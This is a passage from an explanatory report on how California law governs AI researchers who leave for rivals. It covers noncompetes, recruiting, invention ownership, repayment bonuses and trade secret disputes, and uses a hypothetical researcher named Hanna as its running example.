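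Some of the stricter protections in the RAND framework work partly by limiting this kind of knowledge. At the third security level, teams use codewords that reveal nothing about their projects. At the fifth, a researcher in the report's fictional company doesn't know who works in another protected group. At a developer with an open staff directory and descriptive project names, almost every leaver knows which people and projects an intruder should target first.

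This knowledge stays useful until the employer changes the system, regardless of progress elsewhere in AI. Replacing a password takes minutes and changing a codeword is fairly easy, but a building's layout or a team's habit of sharing files too widely may stay the same for years. Rapid hiring can make Hanna's knowledge of who does what less accurate while leaving the weaknesses she noticed in place. Her employer can fix those weaknesses if it knows about them, so it has good reason to ask her before she leaves.

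## What can a California employer forbid after someone leaves?

A California employer can forbid former staff from using its trade secrets or keeping its files, but not from working for a competitor. This matters in AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. A researcher who leaves one of them on a Friday can usually start at another on Monday.

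### The ban on noncompetes

A noncompete is a contract term that bars someone from working for a competitor after leaving a job. Most American states enforce noncompetes that are reasonable in duration and area, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law. California has treated them as void since at least 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from "a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". Hanna's promise not to join a rival would have no legal force, even if she had made it willingly.

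The exceptions are for owners who part with a business. Justia's *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc* (2018), the text of a state appeal court's ruling, lists three: selling a business or a stake in it, dissolving a partnership, and dissolving or selling a limited liability company. Under the sale exception (section 16601), founders who sell all their shares in a start-up can promise the buyer not to run a similar business where the start-up operated. Without such a promise, founders could sell their company and then start a competing one in the same area.

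An employer can't qualify for this exception just by giving someone shares. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical group required a doctor to buy 9% of its stock and agree to sell it back on leaving, and the court called the arrangement a sham. A researcher who receives shares as part of her pay is therefore unlikely to count as selling a business. The exception may also not cover reverse-acquihires, because nobody buys the start-up.

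For about two decades, federal courts read section 16600 as allowing narrow restraints, which close off only a small part of someone's profession. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was an accountant at Arthur Andersen, and his contract let him join another firm. But it barred him for 18 months from serving clients he had worked for, and for 12 months from serving any client of the Los Angeles office, according to Quimbee's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, a summary for law students.

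Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)* (2008) recounts that after prosecutors indicted Andersen in 2002, the bank HSBC offered Edwards, an Andersen employee, a job on condition that he release his claims against Andersen. When he refused, Andersen dismissed him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer. The trial judge upheld his noncompete agreement with Andersen as a narrow restraint, but the California Supreme Court held that even a partial limit on practising a profession is void unless a statutory exception applies. Under that rule, an AI developer couldn't let a departing employee join a rival on condition that she not work on the rival's language models for six months.

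### The 2024 rules and contracts from other states

In *Senate Bill No. 699* (LegiScan, 2023), one of two noncompete laws that took effect in January 2024, California's legislators found that employers were still having staff sign clearly void noncompetes. A void clause can still work if the employee believes it, or if a new employer would rather not risk a lawsuit.

Section 16600.1, one of the new provisions, makes it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell affected staff individually in writing, by 14 February 2024, that the clause was void. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, the notice had to go by post and email, including to former employees who had worked there after 1 January 2022. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that failing to send it could bring a fine of up to $2,500. That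 is a small sum for a large AI developer, though the total grows if a court counts each missing notice separately.

The other provision, section 16600.5, makes a void noncompete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". It also forbids employers to try to enforce one, even against someone who worked in another state. Employees can sue for damages or a court order, and an employer that loses must pay the employee's reasonable legal fees. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) gives the example of an executive who signs a noncompete in Texas, where it may be valid, and later takes a job in California. The section is meant to make that noncompete unenforceable.

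Judges in other states don't have to follow California's rule against noncompetes. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Boston betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In early 2024 he moved to California to work for a competitor. DraftKings sued in Massachusetts, and a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. An engineer who moves from another state to a California AI developer could face the same problem if the former employer sues in its own state.

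People who already live and work in California have more protection. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code generally lets them reject contract terms that would send a dispute to another state's courts or deprive them of California law. The main exception, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), is for employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. Most workers never hire a lawyer to negotiate a job contract, but a researcher with a pay package worth millions probably does, so the best-paid AI staff may be the easiest to bind to another state's rules.

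### Why California rejects inevitable disclosure

Some states let an employer block a former employee from taking a new job even without a noncompete. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can stop someone from taking a similar job at a direct competitor if they couldn't do the new job without using the old employer's trade secrets. The employer doesn't have to show that the person has taken anything or intends to.

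The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), which Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* contrasts with the Californian cases. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for its sports and fruit drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. A federal court in Illinois barred him from the new job for about five months, and an appeals court upheld the order.

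California's Court of Appeal rejected this approach in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte managed the lock maker Schlage's sales to Home Depot, which accounted for 38% of Schlage's sales, according to Proskauer's *FLIR Sys., Inc. v. Parrish, 174 Cal. App. 4th 1270 (2009)*. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and he left for Schlage's rival Kwikset. The court called inevitable disclosure an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", as quoted by the legal publisher FindLaw, and objected that it restricted the job itself as well as the use of secrets. The court also objected that the employee never consented to the restriction and the employer never paid for it, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*.

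The doctrine would suit AI developers unusually well. Hanna can't forget that a method failed, and she could hardly plan experiments at a rival without that knowledge affecting her choices. But the same is true of nearly every experienced researcher, so a court that accepted the argument could keep most of them from changing jobs. In California, Hanna's old employer needs evidence that she has misused its secrets or threatens to, such as a large download just before she resigned. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly bars courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

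### Recruiting former colleagues

Many contracts also forbid former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. *Edwards* did not decide whether these clauses were valid, and employers generally considered them valid until the 2018 *AMN* ruling, according to the law firm Littler.

The California Court of Appeal voided a clause that barred recruiters from approaching their former employer's staff, because it kept them from doing their job. The employer, AMN, supplies hospitals with travelling nurses, usually for 13 weeks at a time, and the nurses counted as its employees during their assignments. Its recruiters had promised not to approach any AMN employee for at least a year after leaving. When four of them joined a competitor, Aya, AMN sued them for recruiting its nurses. AMN had to pay $169,000 of the other side's legal fees, as Seyfarth's *California Appellate Panel Affirms Injunction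 Blocking Use of Employee Non-Solicitation Provision* (2018) reports.

Whether the ruling protects AI researchers is less certain, because they don't recruit for a living. AMN relied on *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), in which another appeal court had allowed a clause that stopped a departing executive from raiding his old company's staff. The AMN judges doubted that *Loral* was still good law after *Edwards*, but they also noted that the executive, unlike AMN's staff, was not a recruiter. In *Barker v. Insight Global* (2019), a federal judge in California declined to limit the AMN ruling to recruiters. Hanna could therefore probably invite her old teammates to follow her, though the California Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

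An employer can still act if the recruiting depends on trade secrets. An unpublished list of who built which part of a model, including each person's pay and share awards, might qualify as a trade secret. The names of former teammates, which Hanna remembers and anyone can find on published papers, almost certainly would not.

### Who owns an employee's inventions

AI developers usually have staff agree that their inventions belong to the company. Section 2870 of the Labor Code bars an employer from claiming an invention that someone developed entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. It has two large exceptions, for inventions that relate to the employer's business or its actual or clearly expected research, and for inventions that result from the employee's work for the employer.

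Those exceptions cover most of what an AI researcher might invent. If Hanna thinks of a better training method on a Sunday, using her own laptop, her employer can probably claim it, because training models is its business. Its claim to a recipe app would be weaker, although a company that sells a general-purpose assistant might argue that even this relates to its plans.

An employee generally owns the ideas she has after leaving. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a designer of surfing attractions had promised to hand over any inventions he made after leaving that were connected with his old job. A federal appeals court, applying section 16600, held the promise void because it penalised him for continuing to work in his field. Ownership can therefore depend on when an employee had an idea, which gives someone about to resign a reason to keep a promising one to herself. The employer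 would have trouble proving that she had the idea before she left unless she had written something down or started testing it.

### Bonuses that staff must repay if they leave

An employer that can't forbid a departure may try to make it expensive through contract terms that require workers to repay money if they leave. These terms have been gaining popularity as governments propose banning noncompetes, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1697 (Kalra)* (2026), an analysis for legislators. In October 2025 California passed a law against them, AB 692, which applied to contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed an amendment, AB 1697, that moved that date to 1 January 2027. The amendment also suspended the earlier version for all of 2026 and made pending claims under it moot.

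For contracts made from January 2027, employers can't charge people for leaving or require them to repay a debt because they left. If an employer breaks this rule, the employee can claim $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026) reproduces the amended law, which has a long list of exceptions. The most important one for AI developers covers discretionary bonuses paid up front, such as signing bonuses, that don't depend on job performance.

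To use it, the employer must put the repayment terms in a separate agreement and give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The amount owed must shrink in proportion to the time served, carry no interest and reach zero within two years. The employee must also be allowed to receive the bonus at the end of the repayment period instead, with nothing to repay. If the employer dismisses the person, it can't ask for the money back unless the dismissal was for misconduct.

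OpenAI has reportedly paid bonuses of up to $1.5 million to keep staff. If Hanna accepted $1.5 million under a two-year agreement and resigned after 18 months, she would have to repay a quarter of it, or $375,000. A rival that badly wanted her could pay that for her. The amendment doesn't settle whether changing a 2026 agreement after the new start date would bring it under the ban. Rosenquist raises this question in *California's TRAP Reset*, a law firm's briefing written just before the governor signed the amendment.

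The California Supreme Court allowed an employer to cancel unvested shares when someone resigns, in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). But in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), it had ruled against a company that cancelled a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. An AI developer can therefore use slow vesting to retain staff, but it runs a legal risk if it takes earned benefits only from those who leave for rivals.

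### Confidentiality, property and loyalty

A duty to keep trade secrets continues after someone leaves, and a court can order a former employee not to use or disclose them. The law is less clear on how far an employer can protect confidential information that isn't a trade secret. Soon after *Edwards*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green thought employers could still stop former staff from using "other protectable confidential information" to win customers, but the AMN judges held that section 16600 protects people who use confidential information in their new work if it isn't a trade secret.

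That case concerned recruiting nurses, so it doesn't mean that a former employee can publish every internal document that isn't a trade secret. But a very broad confidentiality clause can be void. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trading firm that used statistical methods had defined confidential information so broadly that a former employee could hardly have worked in the field again. The Court of Appeal treated the clause as a noncompete in practice and refused to enforce it. An AI developer that claims everything its staff learn about training models as confidential would run the same risk.

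Under section 2860 of the Labor Code, whatever employees acquire through their job, apart from their pay, belongs to the employer. The employer can therefore demand its laptops, documents and code back, including copies in personal accounts. Winning damages for a trade secret is harder than recovering property. AMN alleged that one recruiter had emailed a document about her nurses to her personal address before resigning, but the trial judge found no evidence that she had misappropriated a trade secret.

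Staff also owe their employer loyalty until their last day. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, points out that Section 16600 doesn't remove the duties the Labor Code places on current employees. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an employer can forbid employees to compete with it while they work there. This also applies to people on garden leave, who are still employees.

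### Planning a start-up before resigning

If Hanna decides to found a rival instead of joining one, she can prepare while she is still employed. Until she leaves, though, she can't start competing or use her position to weaken her employer. Some actions that would breach her duty before she leaves are therefore lawful afterward.

| Hanna's action | Before her last day | After her last day |
|---|---|---|
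| Registering a company and meeting investors | Usually allowed, in her own time and without confidential information | Allowed |
| Building a competing product | Likely to breach her duty of loyalty, and her employer may own the result | Allowed if she uses no trade secrets |
| Asking colleagues to join her | Risky, especially if she manages them | Probably allowed if she uses no trade secrets |
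| Copying code or documents for the company | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Recruiting is the hardest of these to judge. In the leading case, *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a legal publisher secretly agreed to work for a competitor. While still president, he helped the competitor choose which of his staff to hire, gave it salary information about them, and misled his own company about what was happening. The California Supreme Court held that he had broken his duty as an officer. It also said that officers may make some preparations to compete and don't always have to reveal them.

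Hanna has more freedom than a company president, but the case shows what to avoid. Telling a close colleague that she plans to leave is unlikely to cause trouble, but using confidential pay records to prepare offers for the whole team probably would. If she leads a research group, she also has a conflict of interest whenever she decides which projects to fund or who works on them, because a decision that hurts her employer could help her start-up.

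An employer that sues too readily can also lose money. FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal imaging equipment, bought the start-up Indigo Systems for $185 million in 2004 and kept two of its officers, William Parrish and Timothy Fitzgibbons. The two later planned their own company in the same field and resigned. FLIR sued, largely on the theory that they would inevitably use its trade secrets, and the courts ordered FLIR to pay about $1.6 million in fees and costs for bringing the claim in bad faith. An AI developer that suspects a departing founder therefore needs evidence before it sues.

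### Why employers can't agree not to hire each other's staff

A developer that can't restrain its employees might ask its rivals not to hire them, but antitrust law forbids this. Companies that recruit the same people compete for their work, and an agreement not to hire suppresses pay, much as price-fixing between shops raises prices. The employees never signed the no-hire agreement and may not know it exists.

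In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements they had made in the 2000s not to cold-call one another's staff, and reached a separate settlement with Lucasfilm. In 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs had complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter. The companies settled by promising to stop, without paying fines.

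About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, saying that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a proposed $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and in 2015 she approved one of $415 million. Together, the two settlements averaged about $6,800 per employee before legal costs. In 2016 federal officials warned that they would treat simple no-hire agreements as crimes.

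AI developers couldn't avoid the rule against no-hire agreements between rivals by describing one as a security measure. A developer can decide on its own not to recruit from a particular rival, but it can't promise this in exchange for the same promise from the rival. A no-hire clause that is part of a real business deal is more likely to be enforceable, because it may protect a legitimate project, but a court can still reject it. In *VL Systems v. Unisen*, published by Justia, a consulting firm argued that its contract with a client had nothing to do with employees' freedom to move. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the no-hire clause because it covered all the firm's staff, including people who had never worked for that client. Since 2024, section 16600 has also expressly covered contracts that the restrained person didn't sign, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

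### The federal noncompete rule

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have brought the whole country close to California's position. It would have banned nearly all new noncompetes for workers and cancelled most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, holding that the FTC had no power to make it.

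The FTC appealed, but after a change of administration it dropped the case in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers whose noncompetes it considered unfair. The United States therefore has no general federal ban on noncompetes, and state law decides most cases. This changes almost nothing for Hanna in San Francisco, but a colleague with the same job in Texas may have a noncompete that a court will enforce.

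## Where does general skill end and a trade secret begin?

Workers can use their general skill in any later job, but not a former employer's trade secrets. California won't stop Hanna from joining a rival, so her old employer depends on trade secret law to limit what she uses there. That law works fairly well for copied files but less well for experience, because much of what a researcher learns is both secret and part of being good at the job.

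### What counts as a trade secret

The two statutes that matter most to AI developers in California are the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the state's version of a model law that most states have adopted. An employer can sue under both at once.

The federal definition of a trade secret, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means.

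Section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code sets nearly the same tests but leaves out the requirement that the information not be easy to discover. Hanna could still argue in a California court that a method was easy to discover, but she would have to prove it.

Information can be a trade secret without being absolutely secret. Judges often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), which summarizes the case law but isn't itself law. Its commentary treats information as secret if competitors would find it difficult or costly to get honestly. Two AI developers can discover the same training method independently and each hold it as a trade secret, as long as both keep it secret.

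A trade secret's value can be small, but it must be more than trivial. An older version of the Restatement covered only information that a business could use continuously, but the American Law Institute dropped that condition. A training trick that gives a developer an advantage for a few weeks can therefore qualify as a trade secret. The employer can show the trick's value indirectly, for example through what it spent finding the trick or what others would pay for it.

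The law expects a company to take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, such as locked rooms, confidentiality agreements, and rules that limit information to people who need it. A developer that lets every employee read every training recipe might still meet that standard if it keeps outsiders out, but a departing employee's lawyers would ask why the company guarded such a valuable secret so loosely. Calling something a trade secret in an employment contract helps the employer's case but doesn't decide it.

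### What counts as misappropriation

Under the federal statute, a person misappropriates a trade secret if she acquires it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. She also misappropriates it if she uses or discloses it without permission, knowing or having reason to know that she learned it under a duty to keep it secret.

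Hanna learned most of her former employer's secrets properly, because that employer showed them to her. She can lawfully remember them, but she breaks the law if she uses them for her new employer or tells her new colleagues about them.

According to the American Law Institute, using a trade secret includes relying on it to speed up research, even if nothing in the finished product resembles it. Changing the method slightly still counts as use if the result derives substantially from the secret. But if the secret contributed very little, the new work counts as independent.

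The old employer rarely has a witness who heard a former employee disclose a trade secret at the new company. A court may infer that the employee used the secret if she knew it and the two companies' methods are very similar. The new employer can answer with dated records showing that its own staff had already developed the method, since independent discovery is lawful, as is reverse engineering.

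The new employer can be liable too if it knew, or had reason to know, that Hanna was passing on something she had a duty to protect. The employer doesn't necessarily avoid liability by deliberately not asking where her ideas come from.

### What a court can order

A court can award damages for the owner's losses, plus any of the other side's gains not already counted in those losses. It can instead set a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, federal law lets the court add up to twice the damages, so a $10 million award could become $30 million. The court can then also order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees, and an employer that brings a claim in bad faith can be ordered to pay the defendant's. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime,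 punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop using or disclosing the secret. Under section 44 of the Restatement, an injunction should last only as long as necessary to protect the owner and remove the other side's unfair advantage. If an insight is valuable for only a few months, much of that time may pass before the judge rules, which leaves damages as the main remedy. These are hard to calculate when the benefit was a slightly better model or a few weeks saved.

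Under federal trade secret law, an injunction can't prevent a person from taking a job. A judge may set conditions on the job, but they must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misappropriate a trade secret, and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also can't conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to practise their profession.

Suppose Hanna leaves for a rival knowing her old employer's plans for its next model, but has taken nothing. A federal judge can't keep her off the rival's model team just because the plans would be useful there. If she had copied the plans to a personal account the night before resigning and then lied about it, the judge could order her to return them and might temporarily bar her from a particular project. In California, even that temporary bar could be open to challenge under section 16600 because it would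 restrict what work she may do.

California law has its own test for threatened misuse of trade secrets. In *Central Valley General Hospital v. Smith* (2008), a state appeal court looked for evidence that someone who holds the secrets has already misused some, intends to misuse them, or wrongly refuses to return them.

The federal limit applies only to injunctions under the federal statute, which expressly leaves state remedies in place. An engineer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure could still lose a new job under that state's law.

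### The general skill rule

Courts in all fifty states hold that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience can't be a trade secret (Camilla Hrdy, *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, 2019). The rule lets people get better at their work and take those skills to another employer, even if their former employer paid for the training.

Hrdy points out that this rule conflicts with another basic part of trade secret law, which lets employers share secrets with staff without losing protection. Employers have to share secrets for staff to use them, but they can no longer protect the information once it becomes part of an employee's general skill. The more thoroughly a company teaches Hanna its methods, the harder it is to say which ones still belong only to the company.

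Section 42 of the Restatement makes former employees liable if they use or disclose an employer's trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence. Under its commentary, whether information is a trade secret or general skill depends partly on how specialised it is. A method peculiar to one company is more likely to be a secret than a skill common across the industry. If the information is so closely tied to an employee's overall experience that protecting it would keep them from getting a comparable job, it ordinarily counts as the employee's general skill.

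Judges can weigh these factors differently. *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets* (Bombard and Santeusanio, 2018) found that Massachusetts courts had long recognised the problem but had not explicitly defined the line. The answer depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a researcher deciding what she can say in a meeting gets little guidance.

No statute states the general skill rule, so it is easy to miss. Hrdy argues that many courts instead ask only whether people outside the company know the information and whether the employee knew it before she was hired. If both answers are no, they treat the information as protectable, even though it may have become part of the employee's skill.

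This mistake would be especially harmful in AI. A carpenter can learn the trade in thousands of workshops, so most carpentry skills are general knowledge by any test. Only a few companies train the largest models, so someone who wants to learn how such a training run behaves has to work at one of them. Nearly everything Hanna learned there is unknown outside and was new to her, and a judge who considered only those two facts could conclude that almost all her professional experience belonged to her old employer.

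The line is even harder to draw when the employee invented the method that her employer owns. Murphy (2021), in *How Can a Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?*, proposes extending the general skill rule to cover an employee's own creative work. This would protect researchers who feel they are being sued over their own ideas, but it would also remove much of AI developers' trade secret protection, because developers' most valuable insights are ideas that their researchers had at work.

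### Secrets held only in memory

Courts used to protect written secrets but not those in an employee's head, according to FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law*. They later came to protect both. The federal definition of a trade secret also covers intangible information, however its owner stores it.

*Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008) applied the modern rule to a client list that a former employee had memorised. Robert Martin, a pension analyst, had no noncompete and took no documents when he left to run his own business. He used his memory of the list to persuade 15 of his old employer's clients to move to him. The Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list that qualifies as a trade secret is protected whether a former employee copies it or memorises it.

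The rule is harder to justify when the employee didn't set out to memorise anything. An employee who studies a table every evening before resigning acts much like someone who photographs it, but another may remember the table just from using it for two years. Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, finds that courts historically did not distinguish between the two. He argues from cognitive science that an employee often shouldn't be liable for remembered information, because she lacks the state of mind that misappropriation requires.

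People often remember a fact without remembering where they learned it. Hanna might suggest a training schedule that she believes she read about in a paper, when a former colleague actually told her about it. Her old employer would reply that the law also covers people who had reason to know. This objection is strongest when the employer had clearly told her that the schedule was confidential, and weakest when she heard the idea in an ordinary conversation years earlier.

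An employee who takes information in memory also leaves no download log, so a court may have to rely on similarities between the two companies' methods. But similar methods are common in a field where researchers read the same papers.

### Knowing that something failed

Information about what doesn't work is sometimes called a negative trade secret. Some older cases protected only secrets the owner was using, which left it unclear whether failed experiments were protected. The American Law Institute and the model law behind California's statute both reject the requirement that a secret be in use. The official comment on the model law gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process won't work, which could be very valuable to a competitor.

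Negative trade secrets are generally protectable in California, but courts and the parties have found them difficult to identify, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*. This is difficult because people also become skilled by learning from failure.

In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), an employer objected that engineers who had left to develop a competing product knew which mistakes to avoid. As the lawyer Maxwell Pritt recounts, the federal appeals court for California would not stop them from using that knowledge, because former employees may use general skill and experience they gained partly in their last job. The decision is older than California's trade secret statute, so it doesn't settle how a court would apply the statute today. Pritt favors protecting knowledge of what to avoid only to the extent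 that it reveals a valuable secret about what works.

A judge can order a departing researcher not to use her old employer's successful method. If she knows that a method failed, the equivalent order would make her keep quiet while her new team spent weeks repeating the experiment, or even recommend an experiment that she expected to fail. A ban on handing over the old employer's test results is much easier to write and obey. The distinction between recorded results and a researcher's judgement is probably also the best guide to liability. A detailed record of 200 failed runs, with the settings and results of each, looks like company information, whereas a researcher's sense that a line of work is unpromising looks like judgement.

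### Methods that are partly public

AI developers often publish a method's main idea and keep the details to themselves. Whatever a company puts in a paper or a patent is no longer secret. But according to the American Law Institute, a combination of well-known parts can still be a trade secret if nobody outside the company knows it. A developer could publish papers on its data filtering and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) while keeping secret how it uses them together.

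A method may still be secret enough to protect if a competitor could reconstruct it only by finding hints in a dozen papers and running expensive tests. A rival that does this work can lawfully use the result, but Hanna can't skip the work by relying on memory and then point to the papers as an excuse.

These rules become risky for employees when a company claims a secret made largely of public parts. Suppose a developer claims a ten-step training recipe as a trade secret, although seven of the steps are published, and Hanna uses two of the published ones. Using a substantial portion of a secret can count as misappropriation, but those two steps were never secret. Graves (2025) warns that recent decisions by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit and a federal trial court in Colorado could let employers bring claims over such parts. He argues that a company could then restrict the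 use of public information by making it part of a larger secret, and that people who change jobs should be free to use any part that isn't protectable on its own.

Model outputs raise a similar problem, because information that anyone can readily get by examining a product on sale isn't a trade secret. When a model writes out its reasoning, users can see that it reasons before answering, but they may learn little about how the developer trained it to do so. The developer can therefore lose protection for the visible feature and keep it for the training method. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend wrote in April 2025 that no court had held that an alleged trade secret had lost protection because of generative AI. But the question is still largely untested, so the lack of adverse rulings is little reassurance to developers.

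A secret can also become public after someone has left. Courts disagree about whether an employee who learned it in confidence may then use it. The American Law Institute's view is that protection ends when the secrecy does, though the person remains liable for earlier misuse. On this view, someone who had used OpenAI's unpublished reasoning methods at a rival in 2024 would still be liable for that after DeepSeek's publication in January 2025. From then on, they could use whatever DeepSeek had published, but not details that were still secret.

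### When an employer must identify its secrets

An employer that sues over a trade secret eventually has to explain what the secret is. In California, section 2019.210 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the employer to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before starting discovery related to it. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and answers from the other.

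It matters whether an employer describes its claimed trade secret before discovery, because discovery lets it see a competitor's work. An employer that hasn't yet described the secret could search the competitor's code, find something similar to its own, and only then call that its secret. An early description also lets the employee compare the claim with published research and with her own skill.

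The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, confirmed in August 2025 that federal law has no such rule. The case, *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (Johnstone, 2025), was a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies that had worked together from 2013 to 2019. Quintara accused Ruifeng of locking it out of its office, taking its equipment and hiring its employees. It sued only under the federal law and claimed nine trade secrets, including customer records, software code and product designs.

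The trial judge borrowed California's rule and ordered Quintara to list the exact elements of each secret, as in a patent. Quintara's longer description divided its claims into 11 secrets. The judge struck out nine of them as too vague. Quintara later dropped one of the remaining two, and a jury found for Ruifeng on the other.

The Ninth Circuit held that the judge shouldn't have struck out the nine secrets at that stage. A federal plaintiff must still describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the trade and the special knowledge of people skilled in it. But whether it has done so is a question of fact, usually decided after discovery or at trial, and the plaintiff can refine its description during discovery.

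This flexibility makes sense because an employer may not know exactly what a former employee took until it sees the evidence, and a precise description can show a competitor where the secret lies. Johnstone also noted that judges can control the process, for instance by first limiting discovery to whether the plaintiff has identified its secrets. A plaintiff that still hasn't identified them after a fair chance can lose without a trial.

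Still, the ruling makes federal claims more attractive to employers. White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*, a law firm briefing, predicts that federal trade secret cases will become easier to bring and maintain. Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit's Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025) suggests that fewer plaintiffs may now add a claim under California law. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California's rule applies to state claims in federal court, so leaving those claims out is the safer way to avoid the rule.

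A vague lawsuit can restrict someone's career even if it fails. Suppose Hanna's old employer claims "methods for training reasoning models" as its secret. She can't tell which ideas to avoid, and her new manager may move her to unrelated work until the case ends. The old employer would then get much of what a noncompete provides without proving that she used a secret. A start-up with little money might withdraw its job offer as soon as it received the complaint.

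The American Law Institute suggests that courts may demand a more specific description of an alleged secret when it is closely tied to skills that former employees can keep. Federal judges can still demand this after *Quintara*, but the employee may have to wait longer and pay for more discovery before the demand helps her.

### Five things Hanna might take

Hanna's case shows how the tests apply. We assume that her old employer uses confidentiality agreements and access controls, which count as reasonable measures.

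| What Hanna has | Can it be a trade secret? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A copied source file | Yes, if it contains valuable unpublished code | Largely settled |
| A memorised table of training settings | Yes, if the settings are valuable and hard to find | Settled for an exact table, arguable for a few rough values |
| Knowledge that a method failed at scale | Possibly | Arguable |
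| Skill at debugging large training runs | No | Settled in principle, arguable where it depends on company-specific details |
| A published technique | No | Settled for the published part, arguable for unpublished details |

The source file is the easiest case. If Hanna sends it to her personal account to use in her new job, she breaks her duty of confidence, and her old employer can act before she runs the code. The file may contain open-source software, which isn't secret, so the employer should identify the parts it wrote itself. An old copy that her laptop backed up automatically is less clear, because she obtained it while doing her job. She should still return it, since it belongs to the company, and using it would be much harder to defend than having forgotten she had it.

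The memorised table might list the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) and the amount of data per step for models of different sizes. If finding those numbers took months of experiments and nobody has published them, the table has value as a secret. Writing it out from memory at the rival would probably be misappropriation. Suggesting that a larger model needs a lower learning rate would not be, because that is common knowledge in the field. A single number that Hanna half remembers, and that a good engineer might have chosen anyway, falls between those examples, and a court could reasonably rule either way on it.

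Knowledge that a method failed at scale passes the secrecy and value tests if the experiment was expensive and unpublished. The dispute is over whether Hanna's memory of the failure is company information or part of her experience. Her old employer has a stronger claim if she describes the experiment and explains exactly where the method broke down than if she merely says she would try something else first.

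An engineer's debugging skill belongs to her, even if she learned to recognise the signs of a failing run on her employer's chips and at its expense. She can use that skill anywhere, but she can't take the employer's private diagnostic software, and a detailed internal list of faults and fixes might be a trade secret even if she remembers it. The risk for her is that a court might consider only whether outsiders have the same skill and, because few do, wrongly treat it as the company's property.

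Hanna can use the published technique as freely as anyone who has read the paper, even if she first learned it at work. She may also know that her old employer tested 50 published techniques and adopted only this one for its best model. That choice isn't in the paper, and knowing it could save a rival a great deal of computing power. The employer could argue that the choice is itself a trade secret, and Hanna could answer that knowing which published ideas are worth trying is what makes a researcher experienced.

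## What have courts done when AI staff left for a rival?

American courts have ordered people who left for rivals to return files and hand over their devices, and have sometimes temporarily barred them from particular work. No court in the main disputes has found that an AI developer improved its models with secrets a recruit brought from a competitor. Several cases ended in a settlement or a dismissal, so much of what the public knows about them comes from complaints, which give one side's untested account.

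### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

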